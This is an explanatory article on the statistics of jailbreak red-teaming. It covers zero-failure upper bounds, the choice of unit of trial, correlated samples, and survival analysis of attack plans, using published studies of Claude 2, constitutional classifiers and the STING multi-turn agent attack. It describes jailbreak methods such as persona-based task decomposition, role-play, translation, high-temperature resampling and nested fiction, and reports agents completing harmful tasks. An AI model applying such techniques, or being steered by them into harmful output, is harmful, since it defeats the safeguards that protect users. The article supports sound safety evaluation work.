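# Choosing the unit of trial when jailbreak testing finds no failures

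## How zero failures become an upper bound

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI system that gets past its safeguards and draws out answers the developer meant to block, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. Developers look for jailbreaks by red teaming, in which they hire, invite or program attackers to attempt them. Sometimes no attempt succeeds. This result is hard to interpret because a short test can easily find no failures whether the safeguard fails once in a thousand attempts or once in thirty.

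Statisticians call this a zero-numerator problem. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives the examples of a surgeon with a perfect record, a vaccine trial without major side effects, and an airline that has never had a fatality. Such records support an upper limit on the risk, which falls as clean trials accumulate, but they don't show that the risk is zero. The zero-failure bound is the highest failure probability compatible, at a stated confidence level, with a test that had no failures.

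The usual shortcut for computing the upper bound comes from medicine. In "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" (*Journal of the American Medical Association*, 1983), Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound at about 3/n after zero failures in n independent trials. (Winkler and colleagues also credit a 1981 note by T. A. Louis.) Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations, none of which had reported a catastrophic injury to a major blood vessel. The upper limits ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

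### Deriving the rule of three

Suppose that the trials are independent and that each fails with the same unknown probability p. The probability that one trial does not fail is 1 − p, so the probability that none of n trials fails is (1 − p)^n.

AdvBench, a public benchmark of adversarial prompts, has 520 items. A model that fails on 1 prompt in 1,000 would get through all of them without a failure 59.4% of the time, according to Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, so a clean run hardly counts against a failure rate that low. A model that fails on 1 prompt in 100 would manage a clean run only about 0.5% of the time. Somewhere between those two rates a clean run becomes a 1-in-20 event. The 95% bound sits exactly there, and finding it takes three lines:

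(1 − p)^n = 0.05

1 − p = 0.05^(1/n)

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 520, the upper bound is 0.57%, or roughly one prompt in 174. The 3 in the rule of three comes from taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 2.996 and p ≈ 3/n.

The shortcut always overestimates the bound, but the error is large only when n is small. Eypasch and colleagues recommend it for n above 30. Browne, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, proposed 3/(n + 1.7), which people can still work out without a computer and which is within about 1% of the exact value when n is at least 3.

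| Clean trials (n) | Exact bound | 3/n | 3/(n + 1.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 60% | 44.8% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 25.6% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 13.8% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 2.95% |
| 520 | 0.574% | 0.577% | 0.575% |

Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, discuss a common rule that lets an AI agent take an action unattended once a person has approved it ten times without a problem. They point out that ten clean approvals cannot exclude a true failure rate as high as 25.9%.

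A tester can also use the formula to find how many trials without a failure a given claim needs. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the counts for 95% confidence: 29 trials to get the bound below 10%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. Each tenfold reduction in the bound takes about ten times as many trials, and a single failure means the tester must use a different formula.

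The tester chooses the 5% in the derivation. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05, and the 3 becomes 4.6. A two-sided 95% interval splits the 5% between its two ends, which raises the upper bound for 520 prompts without a failure from 0.57% to 0.71%. Safety claims usually concern only the upper end, so the one-sided bound is the natural choice, but a reader comparing two published figures should check that both use the same convention.

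### What 95% confidence means

The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct bound. If many teams each tested a different system and computed an upper bound by the exact method, whatever number of failures they saw, the true failure probability would lie at or below the computed bound in at least 95% of those tests. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that this property belongs to a long sequence of intervals from valid models, not to any single interval. They also list selective presentation as one way to break it. If developers publish only the tests that found no failures, the 95% no longer applies to the published bounds.

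So a bound of 0.57% does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular system fails less often than that. Calculating such a probability requires a prior, which states how plausible each failure rate was before the test. Winkler and colleagues show how much the choice of prior matters with an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Radiologists inject a new contrast agent into 167 patients, and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. A prior that treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely gives almost the same limit, but other priors that statisticians regard as equally neutral can bring it arbitrarily close to zero. An informed prior, centred on the old agent's known rate of 0.15%, gives a 95% limit of 0.11%.

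How far a prior can lower the upper bound depends on what was known before testing, and jailbreak testers have less reassuring background knowledge than radiologists. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, a study from the AI developer Anthropic, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried held-out jailbreak attempts on one of the company's models. The model refused 14% of them without added filters and more than 95% with filters on its inputs and outputs. Testers can reasonably fear a high failure rate in a system whose filters nobody has yet attacked.

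The bound is also not an estimate of the failure rate, or of the chance that the next trial will fail. Under the informed prior in the contrast-agent example, the chance that the next patient reacts is 0.022%, about an eightieth of the 1.8% bound. Using a cautious upper bound as an estimate can even make a risk look smaller than it is. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate gives a 1.8% probability that she had the disorder. Winkler and colleagues instead set a prior from what they knew about the test and from talks with medical experts, updated it on the 13,000 negatives, and used the resulting average false-positive rate, 1 in 14,000. That gives a probability of 5.3%, nearly three times as high.

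### The failure event, the unit of trial and the target population

The formula does not specify what n counts. To apply it to a jailbreak test, evaluators must first define the failure event (what counts as the safeguard failing in one trial), the unit of trial (what adds one to n) and the target population (the prompts, attackers or strategies that the claim is about and that the tested ones represent). Published results often leave at least one of the three unstated.

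Whether a test has zero failures can depend on what counts as a failure. In a bug bounty that Sharma and colleagues describe, attackers tried to get answers to ten harmful questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They extracted some harmful information, but no report answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model. The test had zero failures if a failure means ten answers at that level of detail, but if one harmful answer is enough, it had failures and the zero-failure formula does not apply. Grading matters too. As Kaur observes, a judge who also flags borderline answers is counting a different event, with a higher failure probability p.

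The event in that bounty was meant to capture what its organisers feared most, a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues define this as a prompting approach, possibly automated, that reliably bypasses safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a specific domain and extracts highly detailed, specific harmful information. They chose this definition with non-experts in mind. Someone without training cannot check whether an answer is right, so the method has to be reliable. Making a weapon takes many steps, so the method has to work on most questions. General knowledge is not enough to carry out a procedure, so the answers have to be detailed. A narrow jailbreak unlocks only some requests in specific circumstances. The designers of each test decide what counts as "most questions", and this bounty's threshold was ten out of ten at half the detail.

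The event also limits the choice of unit. A single prompt can produce a harmful answer, but a universal jailbreak must succeed across a whole set of questions, so the smallest possible trial is one method, or one attacker, tested on the full set. A developer who finds no universal jailbreak in 20,000 prompts has therefore observed fewer than 20,000 trials of that event.

Whatever the unit, the formula requires independent trials. Two trials are independent if someone who already knows the overall failure rate would learn nothing about one from the result of the other, as with coin tosses. Ten rewordings of the same request are mostly not independent, because a safeguard that recognises the request in one wording will probably recognise it in another.

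Independence fails most clearly when an attacker learns from earlier attempts. A skilled tester reads each refusal, adjusts and tries again, so the hundredth prompt depends on the ninety-nine before it. Kaur argues that the unit here is the campaign, meaning one attacker's or one procedure's whole adaptive effort from a fresh start, and that an expert who sends a hundred probes this way has run one trial. A second trial would mean starting over with a different operator or random seed and no shared knowledge. With no failures, a hundred independent trials give an upper bound of 3%, while one trial gives 95%, which is almost no information.

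The target population is the easiest choice for testers to forget, because it doesn't appear in the calculation. If a safeguard fails on every prompt in one rare language and on nothing else, a test written in English will find no failures however long it runs. The bound will shrink towards zero, even though users who write in that language get past the safeguard every time. Kaur proves more generally that a test with no failures limits the failure rate on prompts drawn the way the test prompts were drawn, but doesn't limit the rate in use at all without a further assumption linking those prompts to real ones.

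Kaur also checked how closely two common benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, resemble real user queries. Prompts within the benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to a sample of 9,089 real queries. Kaur acknowledges that these queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks could look nothing like them and still closely match what attackers send. Settling that would take a large collection of real attack traffic, and Kaur knows of no public one.

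### Which units contain which

Testers can count several things in a jailbreak test, most of them nested inside one another. The smallest is a response, which is one output from the model. A prompt is one message from the user. It may have many responses, because models generate text with some randomness, so the same prompt can lead to a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. A conversation is a series of prompts and responses in which the model can see what came before. An attacker is a person or automated system that may hold many conversations.

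Each attacker usually runs one campaign, though a person who truly started afresh could run more. Organisers can also measure the same work in hours of effort, but hours have no natural boundaries and often have to be estimated from usage logs, as Sharma and colleagues did.

Attack strategies and harm categories cut across this hierarchy. A strategy is a reusable method, such as hiding a request inside a role-play or translating it into another language, and many attackers may use the same one in many conversations. A harm category is a subject that the safeguard should cover, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. One attacker may try three strategies on two categories, so grouping prompts by strategy or category can separate prompts from the same attacker and combine prompts from different attackers.

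A reported attack success rate, the share of trials in which an attack worked, therefore means little unless the reader knows what counted as a trial and how many attempts each trial allowed.

### One invented campaign, counted five ways

Suppose a developer recruits 100 attackers. Each holds 10 conversations of 20 prompts, and the model gives one response to each prompt. Together they use 8 strategies across 5 harm categories. A failure is a single harmful answer, and nobody gets one. Because there are zero failures at every level, any of the five counts can be used as the number of trials in the formula.

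| Unit of trial | n | Zero-failure bound | What the bound would limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 20,000 | 0.015% | The chance that one new prompt gets a harmful answer |
| Conversation | 1,000 | 0.3% | The chance that a new 20-prompt conversation contains a harmful answer |
| Attacker | 100 | 3% | The chance that a new attacker gets a harmful answer within 10 conversations |
| Attack strategy | 8 | 31% | The share of strategies that would produce a harmful answer after similar effort |
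| Harm category | 5 | 45% | The share of categories in which similar effort would produce a harmful answer |

The largest bound is about 3,000 times the smallest, and all five come from the same transcripts. The bounds limit five different quantities, so 0.015% is not the strongest result, even though a developer looking for a headline figure will be drawn to it. It applies to a single prompt. An attacker in this campaign sends 200, and each is another chance to succeed, so the per-prompt bound badly understates the risk from a determined attacker. The 31% bound for strategies looks poor, but it concerns whether a ninth method that nobody tried would work, and the number of prompts provides little evidence about that.

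Each row also depends on its own assumptions, which the formula does not test. The per-prompt figure assumes 20,000 independent prompts, but each attacker wrote 200 of them, probably in a recognisable style. The per-attacker figure assumes that the attackers did not share tips and were recruited from a population similar to the people who will attack the system later. The per-strategy figure assumes that the 8 strategies are a random draw from the methods future attackers will use, but testers normally pick methods they already know. If the safeguard covers only the 5 categories tested, the 45% figure is meaningless because there is no wider population of categories.

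Suppose the developer asks the same 100 people to send 40 prompts per conversation instead of 20, and again no jailbreak succeeds. The per-prompt bound halves to 0.0075%. The other four bounds stay the same because the test still has 1,000 conversations, 100 attackers, 8 strategies and 5 categories.

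## Claude 2's 328 test prompts: counting prompts or responses

In the invented campaign, the model gave one response to each prompt, so the number of prompts equaled the number of responses. Real tests often sample several responses to each prompt, so the tester has to choose whether to count prompts or responses. Anthropic's test of Claude 2 is an early public example. Anthropic released the chatbot on 11 July 2023, with greatly improved safety according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases upgraded Claude 2 AI chatbot with improved safety* (2023). Kaur re-examined the test in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a single-author preprint from July 2026, written at APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security company.

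According to Kaur, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports a test on 328 held-out prompts (prompts set aside for testing). In four cases, the model's response scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal. If each prompt counts as one trial, 4 failures in 328 trials give a failure rate of 1.2%, with an exact two-sided 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%.

But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, at a temperature of 1 (temperature controls how random a model's output is). It therefore scored 1,640 responses but reported the number of prompts with a problem. Kaur points out that users receive responses, so a claim about deployment concerns the share of responses that are harmful. Readers cannot calculate that share from the card because it does not give the number of harmful responses.

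If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the four flagged prompts produced between 4 and 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the 1,640. According to the card, about half of the model's sampled responses to one flagged prompt went wrong. Kaur reads this as a verbal description of intra-cluster correlation, which measures from 0 to 1 how alike the outcomes within a group are. Here, a group is the five responses to one prompt. Someone who knew only the overall rate would expect at most about one response in a hundred to go wrong, but after seeing this prompt fail, they would expect its next response to fail about half the time.

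### The same test with no flagged prompts

If Claude 2 had passed on every prompt, counting the 328 prompts would give a zero-failure bound of 0.91%, and counting the 1,640 responses would give 0.18%. The smaller figure is correct only if the five responses to a prompt are as independent of one another as responses to five different prompts.

Pollsters have the same problem. Interviewing five people in each of 328 households reveals less about a country than interviewing 1,640 strangers, because people who live together tend to resemble one another. The standard correction is the design effect, for which Kaur cites Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling*:

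design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

effective sample size = n / design effect

Here m is the number of responses in each group and r is the intra-cluster correlation. The effective sample size is the number of independent trials that would give about as much information as the correlated ones.

The formula comes from comparing two variances. Let v be the variance of a single pass-or-fail result. If the m results in a group are independent, the number of failures in the group has variance mv. If every pair of results has correlation r, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds rv, so the variance becomes mv + m(m − 1)rv, or mv × [1 + (m − 1)r]. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which is how many times larger the variance is than it would be with independent results.

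With five responses per prompt and r = 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the 1,640 responses are equivalent to about 547 independent ones and the bound is 0.55%. If r = 1, the five responses to a prompt always agree, so four of them add no information. The design effect is then 5, the effective sample size is 328, and the bound is 0.91%, the same as when counting prompts.

### Modelling the correlation directly

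Putting 547 into the zero-failure formula is only a rule of thumb. The exact method applies to a whole number of independent trials, but an effective sample size is usually a fraction (here 546.67) and doesn't correspond to any actual set of trials. The design effect also corrects the variance of a failure rate, whereas the zero-failure bound depends on the probability that every response is clean. Kaur therefore recommends a beta-binomial model, which represents the grouping directly.

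In this model, each prompt has its own failure probability, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1). Once that probability is fixed, responses to the same prompt are independent. The distribution's mean is the overall failure rate p, and its spread determines r. When r is close to 0, all prompts have nearly the same failure probability, whereas when r is close to 1, a few prompts fail almost every time and the rest almost never do.

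With r = 0.5, the probability that all five responses to a prompt are clean is

(1 − p)(1 − p/2)(1 − p/3)(1 − p/4)(1 − p/5)

Each factor is the chance that the next response is clean, given that all the earlier ones were. The second clean response to a prompt therefore carries about half as much information as the first, and the fifth about a fifth. Raising the product to the 328th power and setting it equal to 0.05 gives p = 0.40%. The same calculation for other values of r gives the last column below.

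| Correlation r | Effective sample size | Bound from effective sample size | Beta-binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,640 | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| 0.1 | 1,171 | 0.26% | 0.22% |
| 0.25 | 820 | 0.36% | 0.28% |
| 0.5 | 547 | 0.55% | 0.40% |
| 0.75 | 410 | 0.73% | 0.58% |
| 1 | 328 | 0.91% | 0.91% |

The rule of thumb sets the bound too high here, by more than a third at r = 0.5. Both methods still raise the bound, because a positive correlation makes a run with no failures more likely at any given failure rate.

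A test with no failures provides no estimate of r. All the results are the same, both within and across groups, so the data can't show whether failures would have clustered within groups. The developer has to take r from a test that did have failures, perhaps on an earlier model, or assume the worst-case value.

In the worst case, r = 1, and the five responses to a prompt count as one trial. The resulting upper bound of 0.91% also holds for individual responses, whatever the true correlation, because a prompt is at least as likely to produce a harmful response in five tries as in one. A developer who doesn't know r can therefore safely report 0.91%, provided that the 328 prompts are independent of one another.

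### Prompts built from shared templates

The prompts are often not independent either. Kaur notes that benchmark designers generate prompts from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families. Responses within a family tend to agree, as responses to one prompt do, so the same formula applies with m as the number of prompts in a family.

Even a weak correlation matters when the families are large. At r = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 for families of 10 prompts and 3.4 for families of 25, and the latter reduces the effective sample size to 29% of the nominal one. If 328 prompts without a failure came in families of 25, the effective sample size would be about 96, and the bound would rise from 0.91% to 3.1%. The beta-binomial model gives 1.8%. If the prompts in a family always passed or failed together, the test would have only about 13 independent trials and a bound of roughly 21%.

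This concern arises in practice with AdvBench, whose 520 prompts researchers often replace with a subset of 50 that removes duplicates and near-duplicates. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses such a subset. Counting only those 50 prompts raises the bound for a clean run from 0.57% to 5.8%. A clean run on the full benchmark probably supports a bound somewhere between the two.

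### Success within K attempts

Sampling several responses also changes what it means for a prompt to fail. If one harmful response in five is enough to flag a prompt, a test with 50 responses per prompt will flag more prompts, even though the model is the same. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that attempts are independent. The probability of at least one success in K attempts is then

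1 − (1 − p)^K

In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. They caution that the formula may not apply to requests of different difficulty or to adaptive attacks. Kaur would count each adaptive attack campaign as one trial.

Differences in difficulty can greatly change how many requests succeed at least once over repeated attempts. Suppose success rates again average 1%, but vary between requests according to the beta-binomial model. At r = 0.5, only about 5% of requests succeed at least once in 90 attempts. At r = 1, the figure stays at 1%, because 1% of requests succeed every time and the rest never do. Correlation therefore reduces both the evidence a test provides and what an attacker gains by repeating a request.

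Nguyen and colleagues tested how much repetition helps in practice. They first sent their 50 harmful requests, with no jailbreak added, to Llama 2-7B, a small open-weight model. With one response to each request, all three of their automated judges reported zero successes. They then sampled 100 responses to each request at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. The results depended heavily on the judge:

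| Judge | Requests with a success, 1 response each | Requests with a success, 100 responses each |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching (no listed refusal phrase) | 0% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Larger language model with written scoring criteria | 0% | 50% |

A developer who ran only the single-response test could have reported zero failures in 50 trials and an upper bound of 5.8%. That bound would have been correct for one response to one request. It is also compatible with the 50% in the last row, because a request with a 0.7% chance of failure per response has a roughly even chance of at least one failure in 100 responses.

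The results over 100 responses are less certain than they look. Some of the apparent successes were incoherent text that contained words from the request. One author read the outputs and put the true figure at about 42% of requests, but used informal and subjective criteria. Repeated sampling also gives a judge more chances to wrongly flag a safe request. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 100 responses for about 63% of safe requests. The researchers did not repeat the whole experiment to see how much the results vary, and they tested only small models.

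### Comparing attack success rates

Researchers usually publish such results as attack success rates. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that the name is misleading because it suggests the share of attacks that succeed. Researchers normally report the share of goals, or harmful requests, that attackers achieve, and an attacker may get many tries at each goal. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and measure it accurately.

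Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a 2023 comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which searches for a string of characters that weakens the model's refusals, had a success rate of 31%. Generation Exploitation, which varies the settings for sampling responses, had a success rate of 89%. But the comparison used one final response per request for the first attack and the most promising of 392 for the second (8 responses at each of 49 settings). A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. A fairer test would have given Greedy Coordinate Gradient 392 tries as well, using the strings it produced during its search.

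They then checked whether the sampling settings mattered on their own. For each of 100 harmful prompts, they sampled 49 responses at each of the 49 settings, using the 7B and 13B versions of the model. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. Many prompts became less likely to succeed on a single try, while others went from almost no chance to a small one, which becomes a large chance over 49 tries. In beta-binomial terms, this looks like a constant p with a falling r.

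Repeating unmodified prompts can work nearly as well as using purpose-built jailbreaks. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified prompts from an earlier benchmark to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. In that benchmark, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough. Many of the prompts were not clearly harmful (one was a request for tips on using adult dating apps), so both percentages are poor measures of danger.

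The number of attempts allowed can also change which attack ranks higher. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on Vicuna-7B, another small open-weight model. Rewriting, which rephrases the request repeatedly, succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 responses each. DeepInception, which hides the request in layers of fiction, succeeded on 32% with one response each. When both were limited to five responses per request, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. Rewriting also went from five separate starting points to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

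Judges add another source of error, which Chouldechova and colleagues express in a formula. If a is the true success rate, the rate that a judge reports will on average be

(share of real successes it catches) × a + (share of failed attacks it wrongly flags) × (1 − a)

In one example, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. But because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, its estimates average 60% for one and 46% for the other.

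The formula also shows how to correct a zero-failure bound for failures the judge misses. Since false alarms can only raise the reported rate, the true rate is at most the bound divided by the share of real failures the judge catches. If the judge catches 80% of them, the 0.91% bound for 328 clean prompts rises to 1.1%.

### What developers publish about their units

Few developers publish enough detail for these corrections. Kaur did a preliminary review of nine documents from AI developers, including OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the Claude 2 card and Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Only one result was reported with exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. No result was reported with the information on correlation that a reader would need to interpret it.

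Anthropic does name a unit in its online summary of tests on a much newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. For one honesty test, it ran about 4,100 simulated sessions and had another AI model review them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour. A session count is clearer than an unexplained percentage, but to compute a bound, a reader would also need to know how many different scenarios the sessions came from. A thousand sessions that began from the same scenario would raise the same problem as five responses to one prompt.

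Nguyen and colleagues recommend that researchers state whether a success rate counts individual responses or goals with at least one success, and show how it changes with the number of attempts. Researchers can do neither later without detailed records. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the saved data from earlier work was not detailed enough to reanalyse. For Claude 2, the number of harmful responses to each of the four flagged prompts would have been enough to calculate the per-response rate and roughly estimate r.

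## Two automated test sets: counting conversations and attack strategies

In the Claude 2 test, every prompt began a new exchange with the model. Some attackers instead hold a conversation, basing each message on the model's earlier replies. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) automated these attacks on AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as web search or a social media account.

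Their system, STING, uses language models in four roles. A planner invents a harmless-looking persona and divides a harmful task into steps. An attacker plays the persona and asks the agent to carry out the steps in order. After each reply, one judge checks whether the agent refused and another checks whether it completed the current step. The attacker uses their feedback to write the next message. The agent fails if it completes every step of a plan.

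The tasks came from the public test set of AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents. The set has 44 scenarios, each worded four ways (with more or less detail, and with or without hints about which tools to use), for a total of 176 tasks. STING tried up to ten plans per task, with up to ten messages each, and stopped at the first success. Talokar and colleagues call these plans "strategies", but the planner writes each one for a single scenario, so a plan is not a reusable attack strategy.

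| Model behind the agent | Harm score, one message | Harm score, STING | Tasks broken within ten plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 72.7 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 61.8 | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 50.9 | 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 34.1 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 32.3 | 29% |

The results are for attacks in English on models from 2025. The harm score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much of the harmful task the agent carried out, according to a checklist for each scenario. For DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the last column averages the published rates with and without tool hints.

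The two measures can move in opposite directions. Tool hints raised GPT-5.1's harm score from 31.4 to 36.7 but lowered the share of tasks broken from 50% to 39%. One reason is that models sometimes completed a step from their own knowledge, without the tool use that earns credit on the checklist.

### Why a message is too small a unit

All five models failed on some tasks, so the zero-failure bound doesn't apply to any of them. The design still shows what n would be for a model that never failed. Such a model would face all ten plans on each of the 176 tasks, and every plan would run to its ten-message limit.

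| Unit of trial | n | Zero-failure bound |
|---|---|---|
| Message | 17,600 | 0.017% |
| Conversation | 1,760 | 0.17% |
| Task | 176 | 1.7% |
| Scenario | 44 | 6.6% |

The per-message bound is invalid because using n = 17,600 treats every message as a separate try at the same event. An agent fails only by completing a whole plan, and the plans averaged 3.4 steps in one of the study's analyses, so the first message of a typical conversation can't produce a failure. Later messages can, but their chances depend on what came before. If the agent has carried out all but one of the steps, the attacker needs only one more success. If it refused the first step, the attacker is still rewording that request.

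A conversation is the smallest unit in which a complete failure can happen. In this study, little carries over from one conversation to the next, because the planner writes ten plans in one batch before the attacker has tried any of them, and the attacker receives only the history of the current conversation. A human tester would carry lessons between conversations, so Kaur's argument would apply and the whole campaign would be one trial.

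But ten conversations about the same task are still related, because some tasks are harder to break than others. The study's multilingual results show how large these differences are. Talokar and colleagues ran the attacks on three of the models in seven languages, using the same English plans each time. GPT-5.1 failed on between 44% and 53% of tasks in each language. If the seven runs had been independent and all tasks equally hard, it would have failed on more than 99% of tasks in at least one language, but it did so on only 77%.

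Fitting the beta-binomial model to these numbers gives a correlation of about 0.5 between runs on the same task. Each run has up to ten conversations, and single conversations may be less correlated. In the worst case, where all conversations about a task end the same way, a test of 176 tasks with no failures supports only the 1.7% bound.

Even the 176 tasks are not fully independent, since they are 44 scenarios worded four ways each. The study's margins of error for GPT-5.1's failure rate are about 7 percentage points either way, close to what 176 independent tasks would give. If the four wordings of a scenario always passed or failed together, the margins would be twice as wide, and a test with no failures would support an upper bound of 6.6% on the failure rate.

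### Counting plans until the first failure

Talokar and colleagues also analyse how many plans it takes to break a task. They use survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment. Here each task replaces a patient, the number of plans tried replaces time, and the first jailbreak replaces death.

If ten plans all fail on a task, Talokar and colleagues treat the task as censored at ten rather than safe, because an eleventh plan might have worked. Statisticians describe patients who are still alive when a medical study ends as censored too, since the study shows only that they lived at least that long.

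The Kaplan-Meier estimator calculates the share of tasks that survive s plans. Let n_k be the number of tasks still unbroken and under test when plan k begins, and d_k the number that plan k breaks. Then

share surviving s plans = (1 − d_1/n_1) × (1 − d_2/n_2) × … × (1 − d_s/n_s)

Each factor estimates the chance of surviving one more plan, given survival so far. Suppose a tester has ten independent tasks and can try up to four plans on each, but a technical fault ends testing on two unbroken tasks after the second plan.

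| Plan | Tasks under test | Broken by this plan | Share surviving | Share broken so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 8/10 = 0.80 | 20% |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 0.80 × 7/8 = 0.70 | 30% |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.70 × 4/5 = 0.56 | 44% |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.56 × 4/4 = 0.56 | 44% |

Four of the ten tasks broke. Reporting 40% would mean assuming that the two interrupted tasks would have survived the last two plans. Leaving them out would give 4 in 8, or 50%. The Kaplan-Meier estimate, which includes them only for the two plans they faced, is 44%.

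Adding up the last column gives the study's summary measure, restricted mean jailbreak discovery, which is 1.38 here (0.20 + 0.30 + 0.44 + 0.44). It is higher when attackers break more tasks or break them sooner, so it can distinguish between two models that end with the same failure rate. In the study, every unbroken task faced all ten plans, so the estimate at plan ten is the share of tasks broken. The method is more useful when testers spend unequal effort on different tasks.

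The GPT-5.1 results show why a censored task should not count as safe. In English, all ten plans failed to jailbreak the model on 98 of the 176 tasks. When STING ran the same plans in the other six languages, it succeeded on 58 of those 98. For this model, none of the six languages was clearly easier to attack in than English, so many of the new jailbreaks may come from the extra attempts rather than the change of language. The harm scores of all five models also rose by 3 to 5 points between the fifth plan and the tenth, the last in the budget.

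If no task breaks, a tester using survival analysis still needs the zero-failure bound, calculated with the number of tasks or scenarios as n. The estimated survival share stays at 100%, and the usual confidence interval becomes unusable. The version that Talokar and colleagues use takes the logarithm of −ln(share surviving), which is the logarithm of zero when every task survives. Trying twenty plans per task instead of ten would leave the zero-failure bound at 1.7%, but the claim would be stronger because the bound would then limit the share of tasks that break within twenty plans.

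The 0.17% bound uses all 1,760 conversations as n, which also requires assuming that the hazard is the same for every task and every plan. The hazard, a term from survival analysis, is the chance that the next plan succeeds, given that all earlier ones failed. The differences between tasks in the multilingual runs are strong evidence against a uniform hazard.

The hazard also depends on which model writes the plans. When Talokar and colleagues replaced the attacker and judges with weaker models, Qwen3-Next's average harm score changed by less than 3 points. When they also replaced the planner, it fell from 69.7 to 58.8. The difference was much larger between STING and X-Teaming, an automated attack system designed for chatbots. With five plans per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5's harm score was 28.0 under STING and 2.2 under X-Teaming. A developer who had only X-Teaming could have seen almost no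 failures from an agent that STING broke on more than a quarter of tasks. Running more X-Teaming conversations would have lowered the bound without revealing this vulnerability.

### The 5,681 held-out attempts

If the choice of attack method matters so much, testers could count methods instead. The automated test in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* study makes this possible in principle. Sharma and colleagues wrote ten questions about chemical weapons and collected jailbreak techniques from published research and their own red teaming, along with ways of transforming text, such as translation. They combined these techniques to produce a large set of prompts, then kept only those that got a harmful answer from an unprotected model trained to help with any request.

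They held out 5,681 attempts from this set, all using techniques absent from the filters' training data. Fewer than 5% of these succeeded against the filtered model. There may have been as many as 284 successes, and the zero-failure formula does not apply if each prompt is a trial.

However, Sharma and colleagues also report that no single transformation got answers to all ten questions. This is a zero-failure result in which a failure would be much closer to a universal jailbreak. The unit of trial is now one transformation applied to all ten questions, so n is the number of transformations.

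They report this result without giving that number, but the total number of attempts puts an upper limit on it. A transformation needs at least ten attempts to answer ten questions. If each attempt counts towards only one transformation, 5,681 attempts allow at most 568 complete trials.

| Number of trials (n) | Zero-failure bound |
|---|---|
| 20 transformations | 13.9% |
| 50 transformations | 5.8% |
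| 100 transformations | 3.0% |
| 568 transformations (the maximum) | 0.53% |
| 5,681 prompts (the wrong unit for this event) | 0.053% |

Dividing 3 by 5,681 therefore makes the bound at least ten times too small, or about 110 times too small if there were 50 transformations. The correct n could also be lower than the number of transformations. If the filtering step removed some of a transformation's ten prompts, that transformation could not have produced answers to every question, so it was not a full trial.

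The trials also share the same ten questions. If the filters reliably block one of them, no transformation can get all ten answered, however many the tester tries. The result would then depend mostly on that question and very little on the transformations. A developer could let readers check for this by publishing how many questions each transformation got answered. A best score of nine would be much less reassuring than a best score of two, although both count as zero failures.

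### Problems with counting strategies

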